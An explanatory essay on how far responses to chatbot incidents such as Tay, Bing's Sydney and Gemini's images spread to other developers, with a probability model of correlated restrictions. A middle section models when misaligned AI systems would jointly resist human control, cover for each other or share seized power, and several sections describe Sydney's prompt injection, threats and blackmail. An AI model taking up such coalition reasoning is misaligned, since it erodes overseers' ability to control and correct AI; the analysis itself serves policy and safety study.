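# How far responses to AI chatbot misbehaviour have spread beyond the developer at fault

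## What does it mean for a response to spread, and why does it matter for misaligned AI?

Since 2016, several well-known chatbots have publicly embarrassed their companies. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it produced racist and sexist posts. In February 2023, the chat feature of Microsoft's search engine Bing, whose internal name Sydney came up in long conversations, sent some users threats and others declarations of love. In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler in July 2025, and around the start of 2026 it produced sexualised images of real people at users' request.

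Each of these was an incident, meaning a publicly reported case in which an AI system produced output or took actions that its developer disowned or others condemned. Each also drew a response, which here means anything a developer, rival, government, customer or the public does because of an incident. A response can affect only the chatbot that caused the trouble, spread to companies whose products were not at fault, or lead to a law that covers all of them.

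The developer, also called a lab, is the company that trains or operates the AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the AI model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat window. To change a chatbot's behaviour, a developer can train the model further, which takes time and money. It can also rewrite the system prompt, which may take minutes. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation.

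Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole. Their example is an early version of an unnamed leading chatbot, whose messages to one user included "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". They leave open whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. Their wide definition also covers Tay, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives as an early case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Most fears about advanced AI concern a narrower kind of system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Tay had no aims in any useful sense; it picked up what hostile users typed at it. From here on, "misaligned system" has the narrower meaning.

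### How far a response reaches

Reach has five levels. The examples in the table are invented, with company A at fault and B, C and D as its rivals.

| Level of reach | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The product | The developer, a regulator or a customer alters, limits or withdraws the system at fault | A switches off its chatbot |
| 2. The rest of the developer's business | The same company's other products, staff or plans | A delays its next model and replaces a manager |
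| 3. Voluntary changes by other developers | Rivals alter their own systems without an order to do so | B tightens the filters on its chatbot |
| 4. Official scrutiny of other developers | Authorities question companies whose systems were not at fault | A regulator asks B, C and D about their safeguards |
| 5. A rule for a whole class of systems | Legislators or regulators bind every system of some kind | A parliament forbids the behaviour for all chatbots |

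A response spreads beyond the developer at fault only when rivals change something, rivals come under scrutiny, or a general rule is made. These levels need not be reached in order. A parliament can pass a general rule when no rival has changed anything, and a regulator can question rivals without any further result.

The reach of a response is separate from its severity. A permanent ban on one developer's chatbot is harsh but narrow, while a duty on every developer to label generated images is mild but wide. Reach is also separate from the number of countries that act. If ten national regulators open cases against the same chatbot, other developers' chatbots are unaffected. A rule for all chatbots has greater reach, even if only one country adopts it.

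Enforcement of an existing law is easy to mistake for a response that has spread. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It applies to many companies, but a case that the European Commission opens under it against one company affects only that company, and the general rule existed before the incident. By contrast, if legislators reacted to an incident by adding a prohibition to the EU AI Act, which sets duties and prohibitions for AI systems and for providers of general-purpose models, they would be making a new rule for a class of systems or providers.

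### When a later act counts as a response

AI policy and AI companies' product plans are always changing, so a change in either can follow an incident without being a response to it. The evidence for a link comes in three grades.

The best evidence that an incident prompted a response is documentary, where the authority or company names the incident in the response itself, for instance in a statute's preamble, a regulator's letter or a developer's announcement. Testimony from officials or employees in an interview, a hearing or a leaked message is weaker because they may have their own motives. A politician gains from appearing to have reacted quickly, and an engineer at a rival company may not want to admit that its chatbot had the same fault.

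The weakest grade of evidence is timing alone, because another developer's announcement can follow an incident by chance. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the other large developers together announce an average of two changes to their safeguards a month, at random times. The chance of at least one announcement in the month after any given incident is then 1 − e⁻², about 86%, even if nobody at those companies paid attention to the incident.

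Even when a document names the incident, the response might have happened anyway. Legislators who have worked on a bill for two years will readily cite last month's scandal to support it, though the scandal may have changed one clause, the date of the vote, or nothing. The record also misses some responses. A developer that sees a rival's embarrassment and quietly fixes its own system leaves no public trace, so the record probably understates voluntary changes by other developers more than it understates laws, which legislators pass in public.

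### Correlation as a ratio

Reach describes what happened after one incident. Arguments about future AI systems need something more general, namely whether misbehaviour by one system raises the chance that people restrict others as well. Responses with that property are correlated. Let A be the system that misbehaves and B a system from another developer, and fix a period such as a year. The strength of the correlation is then a ratio of two probabilities:

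P(restrictions on B, given that A misbehaved) ÷ P(restrictions on B)

The denominator is the probability that B faces restrictions, before anyone knows what A will do. A ratio of 1 means that A's conduct doesn't change what an observer should expect for B. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the denominator is 4%. If the probability rises to 5% in a year when A misbehaves, the ratio is 1.25 and restrictions on B are nearly independent of A's misbehaviour. If it rises to 40%, the ratio is 10, and anyone with a stake in B has good reason to watch A.

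The ratio should be reported with its base rate. A rise from 0.1% to 1% also gives a ratio of 10, but it adds only 0.9 percentage points to B's risk, compared with 36 for the rise from 4% to 40%.

The ratio also has a ceiling, because the ordinary probability already includes the years in which A misbehaves. It cannot exceed one divided by the probability that A misbehaves, so a ratio of 10 is possible only if that probability is 10% or less. Suppose A misbehaves in one year out of ten, and B faces a 40% chance of restrictions in those years and none in the others. B's ordinary risk is then 0.1 × 40% = 4%, and the ratio is 10. If some chatbot misbehaves every year, the resulting wariness is already part of the ordinary probability, and the ratio stays close to 1 however wary people are.

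Finally, the ratio is symmetric. It equals the probability that both events happen divided by the product of their separate probabilities, so it also measures how far restrictions on B raise the probability that A misbehaved. A high value therefore shows that the two events are associated, but not that A's misconduct caused the restrictions on B.

### Spillover and common cause

Two different processes can produce a high ratio. In spillover, people extend their judgement of one AI system to others that did not misbehave. With a common cause, several systems share a fault, for instance because their developers used similar training methods, and people restrict each system for its own behaviour.

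Common causes are a realistic worry because some faults come from the training method. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Any developer who trained an agent this way would risk the same result. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but did not make the answers right more often. Many developers train their models on human ratings, so this fault could turn up in several products. But each developer writes its own system prompt, so if A misbehaved because its prompt was badly worded, that is little reason to expect trouble from B.

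Another example with invented numbers shows how far a common cause can mislead. Suppose that systems A and B use the same training method, which has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault. If it does, each system misbehaves with probability 50%, independently of the other; otherwise neither does. The authorities restrict a misbehaving system with probability 80% and leave a well-behaved one alone. B's ordinary risk of restrictions is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 4%. If A misbehaves, the method must have the fault, so B's risk rises to 0.50 × 0.80 = 40%. That is ten times higher, although no official has held A's conduct against B.

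The clean measure of spillover therefore counts only cases in which B behaved:

P(restrictions on B, given that A misbehaved and B did not) ÷ P(restrictions on B, given that B did not misbehave)

In the worked case, a well-behaved B faces no risk whatever A does. If the authorities had a 1% chance of restricting a well-behaved system for unrelated reasons, the clean ratio would be 1% over 1%, or 1. If B had behaved throughout and its risk had still risen from 4% to 40%, the clean ratio would be 10, and the whole increase would be spillover.

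Real cases are harder to classify. After developer A misbehaves, regulators may examine developer B for the first time, find a fault that had been there for years, and restrict B because of it. The restriction would not have happened without A's misbehaviour, but it responds to B's own conduct, so only the examination counts as spillover. This is one reason to record scrutiny of other developers separately from rules.

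Spillover can also be fair. An official who knows that A and B share a training method has some reason to suspect B before B does anything wrong. Ordinary people seem to generalise from much weaker evidence. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, found that participants who read about one AI's misconduct also thought worse of AI systems in general, though a low opinion in a survey falls short of a restriction.

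### The shared-interest argument

The distinction matters because misaligned systems might behave differently if they expected responses to spread. Suppose several such systems exist, built by different developers. Their aims would probably differ from each other's as well as from human aims, so they would be competitors, and humans might hope to enlist one against another. But if humans restrict every system whenever one openly misbehaves, each system loses when people catch another, whatever the other was trying to achieve. That policy would give systems with nothing else in common a shared interest in resisting human control.

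In a simple model, a broader response to one AI system's misbehaviour gives other misaligned systems more reason to join it. Suppose system A has openly defied its developer, and system B can stay quiet or join in. B values staying free to pursue its aims at 1 and being restricted at 0. Let p be the chance that humans restrict B even if it stays quiet, and s the chance that joint resistance succeeds. Staying quiet is worth 1 − p to B and joining is worth s, so B is better off joining when s is greater than 1 − p. If p is 5%, joint resistance needs a better than 95% chance of success for B to be better off joining. If p is 40%, the threshold falls to 60%, and if humans restrict every system without exception, B is better off joining whenever success is possible. Because p is B's own estimate, a false belief that humans would restrict every system would affect its choice as much as a true one.

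Goldstein makes a closely related argument about when conflict between humans and AI systems would turn into war. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. In the scenario he thinks is perhaps most likely, existing states enslave AI systems as a class, which gives those systems a "powerful incentive" to begin a civil war. They would not need their own government, because loosely coordinated systems could still disrupt human government through something like guerrilla warfare. The incentive in this scenario comes from a standing policy towards AI systems, and correlated responses are one way a single system's misconduct could lead to such a policy. The public record since 2016 offers some evidence on whether humans would respond this way, although it is unclear how well reactions to chatbots predict reactions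 to a misaligned system.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility that systems with different goals would agree to share whatever power they won, in some cases after giving each other verifiable assurances. A system that expected a share would have less need to ensure that its own goals survived training. This bargain rests on a prospective gain, and correlated responses would add a threat that all the systems faced together.

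The argument could fail even if humans did restrict AI systems broadly. Systems that lie to humans and break the law to win power have little reason to trust one another's promises, and humans can make their own offers, backed by contracts and courts. On the other hand, AI systems might exchange proposals much faster than humans can follow, or inspect each other's code for signs of bad faith.

If B suffers whenever A is exposed, B gains from hiding A's misconduct, but it also gains from preventing that misconduct or reporting it early, while the damage is small. A threat against a whole group can lead its members to cover for each other or to police each other. Which happens depends on whether B expects humans to spare a system that helped them, so it again depends on p.

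Broad responses can still be right. A warning shot, meaning an incident serious enough to alert people to a danger but not to cause a catastrophe, is of little use if people think it concerns only one product. If A's fault comes from a training method it shares with B, restricting only A leaves the same fault in B. The worry applies to restrictions imposed on B regardless of what B has done. A government that commits in advance to basing its treatment of B on evidence about B, and does so, keeps most of the value of the warning and gives B less reason to side with A.

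## Did the reactions to Microsoft's Tay and Bing's Sydney reach beyond Microsoft?

Microsoft's chatbots caused two of the earliest well-known incidents, seven years apart, and nearly all the documented responses came from Microsoft. There is little evidence that the reactions spread further. Some testimony suggests that Tay worried people at Google, and a US senator's letter to five companies mentions Bing's chatbot. One reporter linked Sydney to a limit on Google's chatbot Bard, and a rival lab later used Sydney as an example in its research.

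### Tay on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote in the style of a 19-year-old woman and picked up phrases from the users it talked to. Users soon found that it would repeat whatever they told it to repeat, and some used this to make it post racist and antisemitic messages. Tay also posted such messages without being told to repeat them. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied that it was made up. Microsoft began deleting posts, then suspended the account about 16 hours after the launch, by which time Tay had posted more than 96,000 times.

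Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. On Thursday, it called Tay a machine learning project and said that some of its responses were inappropriate as it learned (Ingram, 2016). The same day, a spokesperson blamed users, telling eWeek that some of them had coordinated to abuse Tay's commenting skills (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). In Friday's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, still blamed hostile users, writing that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability. But he also said that his team, though prepared for many kinds of abuse, had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and that Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

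Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March staff accidentally put it back on Twitter during a test. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, Tay posted about drugs and then got stuck repeating messages, which affected more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and never brought it back.

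Lee blamed Tay's behaviour on one exploitable feature and a hostile crowd on Twitter. That explanation gave other developers little reason to act, since a chatbot that did not learn from strangers in public would not seem to be at risk. He also said that AI systems feed off both good and bad interactions and that the challenge is as much social as technical, but he offered this as a reason to keep testing in public, with care.

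### Microsoft's other chatbots

Microsoft ran other chatbots similar to Tay, and they offer a small test of spillover. It had run XiaoIce in China since 2014, with some 40 million users according to Lee, and it had a similar chatbot in Japan called Rinna. Microsoft built Tay to find out whether XiaoIce's success would carry over to a very different culture, and press accounts from the time describe Tay as similar to XiaoIce or based on it.

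There is no sign that people at Microsoft held Tay's conduct against chatbots in general. Microsoft's other chatbots, XiaoIce and Rinna, would have been the obvious ones to restrict, but Lee's apology presents XiaoIce as a success. XiaoIce reached its sixth generation in July 2018, and in July 2020 Microsoft moved the business into a separate company. Within hours of Tay's second withdrawal, Microsoft's developers presented a plan to build many more products around conversation.

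Microsoft's correction after Tay is easier to see in Zo, the English-language successor it launched in December 2016 on the messaging app Kik, away from Twitter. Zo avoided anything political. The Hustle's *Why, though?* recounts a complaint by the news site Quartz that Zo was an overcorrection, since it would not talk about the Middle East even with a user who lived there. Even so, a BuzzFeed News reporter got Zo to disparage the Quran. The response to Tay therefore spread within Microsoft, but in this case only to the product that replaced Tay.

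In a February 2023 interview reported in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023), Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" in the company's work on AI safety and ethics. He said the lesson had not been to give up on such products. On his account, Microsoft wrote down principles and built them into its work, so its staff resisted less than one might expect when OpenAI offered a new breakthrough. Mollman concludes that Tay helped prepare Microsoft for its partnership with OpenAI, in which it invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $2 billion by 2021.

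If Mollman is right, a public failure made Microsoft more willing to release chatbots. But the evidence is Scott's own account, given three days after Microsoft launched its new Bing, when he had good reason to present the company as experienced and careful. A week after the interview came out, Microsoft had to restrict the new Bing, so whatever it learned from Tay didn't prevent a second incident.

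No regulator appears to have opened a case over Tay, and no legislature appears to have proposed a rule because of it. This may be partly because Microsoft withdrew the free, experimental product before most officials could have heard of it, and because neither the Digital Services Act nor the EU AI Act existed in 2016.

### Did Tay make Google cautious?

The case for a wider effect rests on Google, which had a capable chatbot years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but kept it from the public. Several reporters have suggested that Tay was one reason.

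The most specific account is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Fox Business. A Google engineer, Daniel De Freitas, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project around 2018. While he and others refined it in private, the reporters write, some employees worried about the risks of such programs because of what had happened to Tay. After Google described Meena in a 2020 research paper, the team asked to release it, at least in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused. Noam Shazeer, a veteran Google engineer, joined the project, which was renamed LaMDA. He and De Freitas left in late 2021 to found a start-up, frustrated that they could not release their chatbot to the public.

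There is second-hand testimony that some Google employees were thinking about Tay, but nobody in the article says that it influenced the leaders who turned Meena down. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, said they did so because Meena fell short of Google's AI principles on safety and fairness, which the company had adopted in 2018 after employees protested against a military contract. The reporters attribute Google's caution to its own controversies, including disputes over bias and the 2022 dismissal of Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea after his claims caused controversy inside the company.

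*Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the tech giants as "skittish" since Tay and similar debacles. The reporters interviewed six current and former employees of Google and Meta, but they attribute the sentence about Tay to nobody. Their sources described a general fear of bad publicity inside Google, for instance if a model showed bias. They also gave a commercial reason for delay, because a single chatbot answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of search results. Gizmodo likewise offered Tay as an example that Google could point to, after describing a staff meeting where the company's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had talked about bias, toxicity and invented facts.

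The reasons that Google's representatives and a former employee gave for holding back chatbots would have applied even without Tay. In December 2022, Google said it feared for its reputation if a chatbot gave plausible answers that were badly wrong, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Shazeer, who had worked at Google, told Business Insider (2023) that large companies worry about launching "projects that can say anything" and weigh the risk against the gain. Tay fits that description, but he named no incident in his answer.

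All these accounts date from the months after ChatGPT appeared, when journalists were trying to explain how Google had fallen behind. Tay was a famous story that seemed to explain it, and interviewees were recalling choices made several years earlier. Meta's behaviour in 2022 also counts against a strong effect. In August, six years after Tay, its chatbot Blenderbot made racist remarks, and Meta defended it and left it running, even though employees had to answer questions about publicity risks before each launch. In November the company did withdraw Galactica, a tool that summarised scientific research, three days after its release, because critics had found its summaries inaccurate and biased.

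Tay was therefore at most a minor influence on voluntary restraint at one other developer. The evidence is testimony about employees' worries, unsupported by any document. That restraint gave way to competition after ChatGPT's success, when Google declared a "code red" and proposed a faster route through its safety reviews, and Meta employees circulated memos asking for quicker approvals.

### Sydney and the limits on Bing chat

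Microsoft announced its new Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and began letting people use the chat feature the same day. The chat ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed on 14 March. On 8 February a student named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt by typing instructions that overrode its own, a technique called prompt injection. The prompt included the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, and an instruction not to disclose it.

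Over the following week several users published hostile conversations. Marvin von Hagen had posted the chatbot's hidden rules on Twitter. When he asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it found his post through a web search and told him "my rules are more important than not harming you". It told an editor at The Verge that it had spied on a Microsoft developer, fallen in love with him and murdered him. It also threatened to blackmail the philosopher Seth Lazar, in a message that *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes without naming the product. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, it said it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife.

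Microsoft had been testing Sydney in India, and on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, someone there complained on the company's support forum that the chatbot was misbehaving and posted a hostile exchange.

Microsoft explained the chatbot's behaviour on the evening of 15 February, hours before Roose's column appeared, as GeekWire noted. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, the Bing team wrote that in chats of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". The team wrote that this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes mirrored users' tone.

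On 17 February Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. In its announcement, the company argued that most users would barely notice, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. Microsoft also rewrote the system prompt so that the chatbot would end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and would refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. Some furious users called the product useless, and a few claimed that Microsoft had "lobotomized" a sentient being.

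Microsoft started to loosen the limits within days. Its post the following week, *The new Bing and Edge*, opens by thanking users for their passionate feedback, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes the company's promise to bring back longer chats responsibly.

| Date (2023) | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February, launch | no limit | no limit |
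| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft made smaller changes in between, including a daily limit of 100 on 24 February. Digital Trends reported that the limit per conversation had briefly fallen from eight back to six. When Microsoft raised the limits to 10 per conversation and 120 per day on 8 March, its vice-president Yusuf Mehdi said that steady engineering progress had given the team confidence to expand the test. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* joked that the increases could become a weekly story.

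Microsoft raised both of Bing Chat's limits sixfold in 104 days. By the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023), users could have 20 turns in one conversation, more than the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said the trouble arose. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports the June limit. Either Microsoft had improved the model enough to trust it in long chats, as Mehdi implied, or it had decided to accept the remaining risk. In February 2024 users still found prompts that made the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, threaten people and encourage suicide. Microsoft replied that these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters.

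Sydney did not slow the rest of Microsoft's business. Weeks after the launch, Microsoft reported in its release notes that it had added Bing chat to its mobile apps and to Skype, and it announced that Bing was coming to the Windows 11 taskbar. It was also limiting how long people could talk to the chatbot during this period.

OpenAI had the most direct reason to react, because its model produced the messages. At first neither its chief executive, Sam Altman, nor Microsoft's Satya Nadella would confirm that the model was GPT-4. OpenAI does not appear to have publicly cited Sydney as the reason for any change to ChatGPT or GPT-4, and it released GPT-4 in its own products about four weeks after the hostile conversations. According to press reports, OpenAI's board did not know that the tests in India had been approved, and this contributed to its decision to remove Altman in November 2023. The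 reported complaint was about who had known of the tests, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI judged Sydney's behaviour.

### Bard's conversation limit

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and opened it to a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March. The Sydney conversations took place between Bard's announcement and its opening. If the reaction to Sydney changed another developer's product in this period, that product was most likely Bard.

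One report suggests that the reaction to Sydney reached Google. SecurityInfoWatch's *Google launches Bard, its answer to ChatGPT* reported that users could interact with Bard only "a handful of times" per session. It explained that language models are more likely to behave erratically in long conversations, and cited the strange replies Bing had produced at the end of long exchanges. Google would not confirm what the limit would be at launch. A Digital Trends reviewer, however, found no strict limit on queries, and wrote that Bard avoided arguments like Bing's by agreeing with the user and moving on. Bard may have had a limit that the reviewer never reached, or the two accounts may simply conflict.

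Even if the limit existed, its connection to Sydney is the reporter's inference, and a common cause explains the limit equally well. Long conversations cause problems for any language model of this kind, and Google had been testing its own chatbots for years, so its engineers could have chosen a short session without any influence from Bing. Google does not appear to have named Sydney as the reason. The evidence for a connection is therefore the timing and a plausible mechanism.

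Google's broader caution had other causes. Fortune (2023) attributed the gradual rollout to commercial risk, since billions of people reach the internet through Google's search engine and a badly behaved chatbot could damage the advertising business behind it. Mollman also reports that Google's own demonstration of Bard in February contained a factual error, after which the company lost $100 billion in market value.

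Sydney did not stop Google from launching Bard, whose waiting list opened 32 days after Microsoft limited Bing's chatbot. Google told the Wall Street Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about the technology, it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect.

### Senator Bennet's letter

The best-documented reaction to reach beyond Microsoft is a letter from Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado. On 21 March 2023, the day Bard opened, he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Snap, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. He was concerned about how quickly companies were building chatbots into products that children and teenagers use.

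Bennet (2023) named Bing and described how it declared its love to a New York Times reporter, claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams, and threatened to blackmail a professor. These examples followed a longer passage about My AI, the chatbot that Snap had introduced on 27 February. When a Washington Post reporter posing as a 15-year-old told My AI that his parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, it suggested ways to move the app to a device they would not know about. It advised researchers posing as a 13-year-old girl on how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Bennet also mentioned that OpenAI's older model GPT-3 had urged a research account to commit suicide.

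He asked each company five sets of questions:

- what safety features it had, or planned, for younger users of chatbots
- whether it had assessed the possible harms to them before release, and what it had done about those harms
- how it audited the models behind its public chatbots, and whether the audit was public
- what data it collected from younger users and how long it kept the data
- how many staff worked on safe deployment, and how many of those specialised in younger users and had a background in AI ethics

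Bennet's letter gave the companies 38 days, until 28 April, to answer. He signed it alone, cited no statute or subpoena and threatened no penalty, so it could not by itself force them to reply or restrict their chatbots. Nextgov's *'Alarming Content' from AI Chatbots Raises Child Safety Concerns, Senator Says* and The Star's *Chatbots' 'alarming' output prompts US senator to query tech giants on safety*, a reprint from Bloomberg, list his questions but include no replies from the companies.

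Bennet's letter counts as official scrutiny of other developers. He cited misbehaviour by systems from three of the five recipients: Microsoft, Snap and OpenAI. He described no fault in any chatbot from Google or Meta, which received the same questions because they were planning similar products.

Bennet would very probably have written much the same letter if Sydney had never existed. The letter mentions Bing's conversations, which is evidence that he had them in mind, but the dates suggest that they did not prompt him to write. The press had published them between 15 and 17 February, more than a month earlier, while the findings about My AI appeared on 10 and 14 March, the latter a week before he wrote. His subject was children, and far more of them used Snap's app, which reached almost 60% of American teenagers. Nextgov and Bloomberg both singled out Snap for their examples, and neither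 mentioned Bing's messages to the reporter.

The three systems at fault also shared a supplier, OpenAI. Bing ran on GPT-4, My AI used OpenAI's GPT technology, and GPT-3 was OpenAI's own model. An official who saw trouble in all three could reasonably suspect the shared technology, and would have had good reason to question OpenAI and its customers even if one company's fault had cast no suspicion on others. Of the companies questioned, only Google and Meta had neither a fault on record nor a connection to OpenAI.

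People who wanted stronger rules also cited Sydney. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time magazine that Sydney was the type of system he expected to "become existentially dangerous". In July 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation with Sydney when he argued for regulation in testimony to the US Senate. Both men were advocates with no power to bind developers. No statute or regulation appears to give Sydney as its reason, so the incident does not seem to have produced a rule for a whole class of systems.

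### Sydney in later models and research

Sydney reached other developers' systems through training data, without anyone deciding that it should. Companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which after February 2023 included many articles about Sydney and Kevin Roose. In August 2024 a Twitter user known as xlr8harder showed that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could imitate the Sydney persona and produce a rant about Roose. The user had taken the base version, which predicts how a text will continue and has not been trained further to act as an assistant. Roose then wrote about trying to repair his reputation with chatbots, which he believed had come to treat him as a threat, and offered them the message "I come in peace".

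A base model will continue almost any text in the voice the prompt sets up, so an imitation of Sydney shows that the persona was in the training data. It isn't evidence that Llama, or any other company's chatbot, was hostile to Roose in ordinary use. In this case, too, the behaviour spread rather than a response to it. But the episode complicates the distinction between spillover and common cause, because publicity about one chatbot's misconduct can become training material for others and give them a shared fault they didn't have before.

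Anthropic, a rival lab that develops the Claude models, has also studied how such personas arise. It introduced its 2025 research on "persona vectors" with two examples, Bing's Sydney and the July 2025 episode in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers prompted a model to show a trait, such as malice, and then its opposite. They averaged the internal numbers in each condition and subtracted one average from the other. The result, a persona vector, is a direction in the model's internal space that tracks the trait. Developers can measure how far a model moves along it during a conversation or during training, and can add or subtract the vector to strengthen or weaken the trait. The main experiments covered malice, flattery and the tendency to invent facts.

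Anthropic named Sydney in its own publication, so there is written evidence that the incident influenced how a rival described the problem. The evidence that Sydney caused the research is much weaker. The publication came two and a half years after the Bing conversations and only weeks after Grok's misbehaviour, and technical papers often open with a famous failure that had little to do with the decision to write them. The main experiments also used small, openly available models from other companies. The research would count as a voluntary change by another developer only if Anthropic or another lab used the method to alter a product.

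## How did the reaction to Gemini's images reach other companies and governments?

The reaction to Google's image generator went further than the reactions to Tay and Sydney. Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from drawing people in February 2024, and a little over a week later reporters found the same fault in a Meta product. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order on "woke AI" whose first example describes pictures like Gemini's. The order applies to every company that sells language models to the US government. But it came 17 months after the incident, from an administration that was already ending diversity programmes across the government, so the incident may have given the order little more than an example.

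### How the fault arose

At the start of February 2024, Google added image generation to Gemini, the chatbot formerly called Bard, using the Imagen 2 model. On 21 February, users began to complain that Gemini drew the American Founding Fathers as people of colour. Others posted images it had made of a female pope and racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

Image generators learn from huge collections of pictures, which reflect the habits of the people who made them. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* quotes a New York magazine writer who said that Midjourney, an early generator, tended to answer the word "woman" with a slightly sexualised portrait of a white person. Google tried to correct for this kind of stereotype, but the correction went wrong.

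Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players may want more than one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those with a historical setting. Over time the model also became far more cautious than Google had intended, and refused harmless requests that it wrongly treated as sensitive. The missing exception explains the Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms, and the excess caution presumably explains why some users could not get a picture of a white man at all.

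Raghavan did not say how the tuning worked, but Platformer reported that the chatbot rewrote users' requests to add diversity before it produced an image. If so, when a user asked for a German soldier in 1940, the chatbot would add words calling for a mix of ethnicities, and the image model would draw what the altered request described. Fortune reproduced a post by one user who found that asking for more historical accuracy made the pictures less accurate.

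Whether Google meant Gemini to avoid drawing white people matters for the later politics. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any group, and Platformer also thought the refusals were a bug, not a policy. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that Google's staff had probably lacked the resources to do it in the time they had.

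### The pause and the fall in Alphabet's shares

Google admitted on Wednesday 21 February that Gemini was "missing the mark", paused images of people on Thursday and published Raghavan's explanation on Friday, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies*. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's search engine, underlying models and other products. Like Microsoft after Tay, Google attributed the fault to one feature. That same week, it released two open models built from the research behind Gemini.

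The pause lasted about six months. On 28 August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return over the following days with a newer image model, Imagen 3. Paying users would get them first, and only in English. According to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*, Google still barred photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, pictures of children, and gory, violent or sexual scenes.

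Investors reacted faster than regulators. On Monday 26 February, the second trading day after the pause, shares in Google's parent company Alphabet fell 4.5% to $138.75. Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response* put the loss at about $70 billion, while BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet faces 'clear and present danger' of falling short in AI* (2024) put it at $80 billion. The higher figure fits better, since Alphabet was worth about $1.8 trillion and 4.5% of that is roughly $80 billion. The fall since the day of the pause reached 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, according to Dow Jones data in Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*.

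Bloomberg reported that some investors feared Google would fall behind in AI. That is a judgement about Google and, if anything, good news for its rivals. One company's share price can't show how investors react to AI failures in general, which researchers have studied separately.

### The same fault in Meta's Imagine

On Friday 1 March, eight days after Google's pause, Meta's image generator Imagine was still making similar pictures. Imagine ran on a different model, called Emu, which Meta had trained on public Facebook and Instagram images. For Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini*, reporters typed a handful of prompts into it:

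- Imagine refused the prompt "pope", but a request for a group of popes produced Black popes.
- Many pictures of the Founding Fathers showed a diverse group.
- "A group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women.
- "Professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms.

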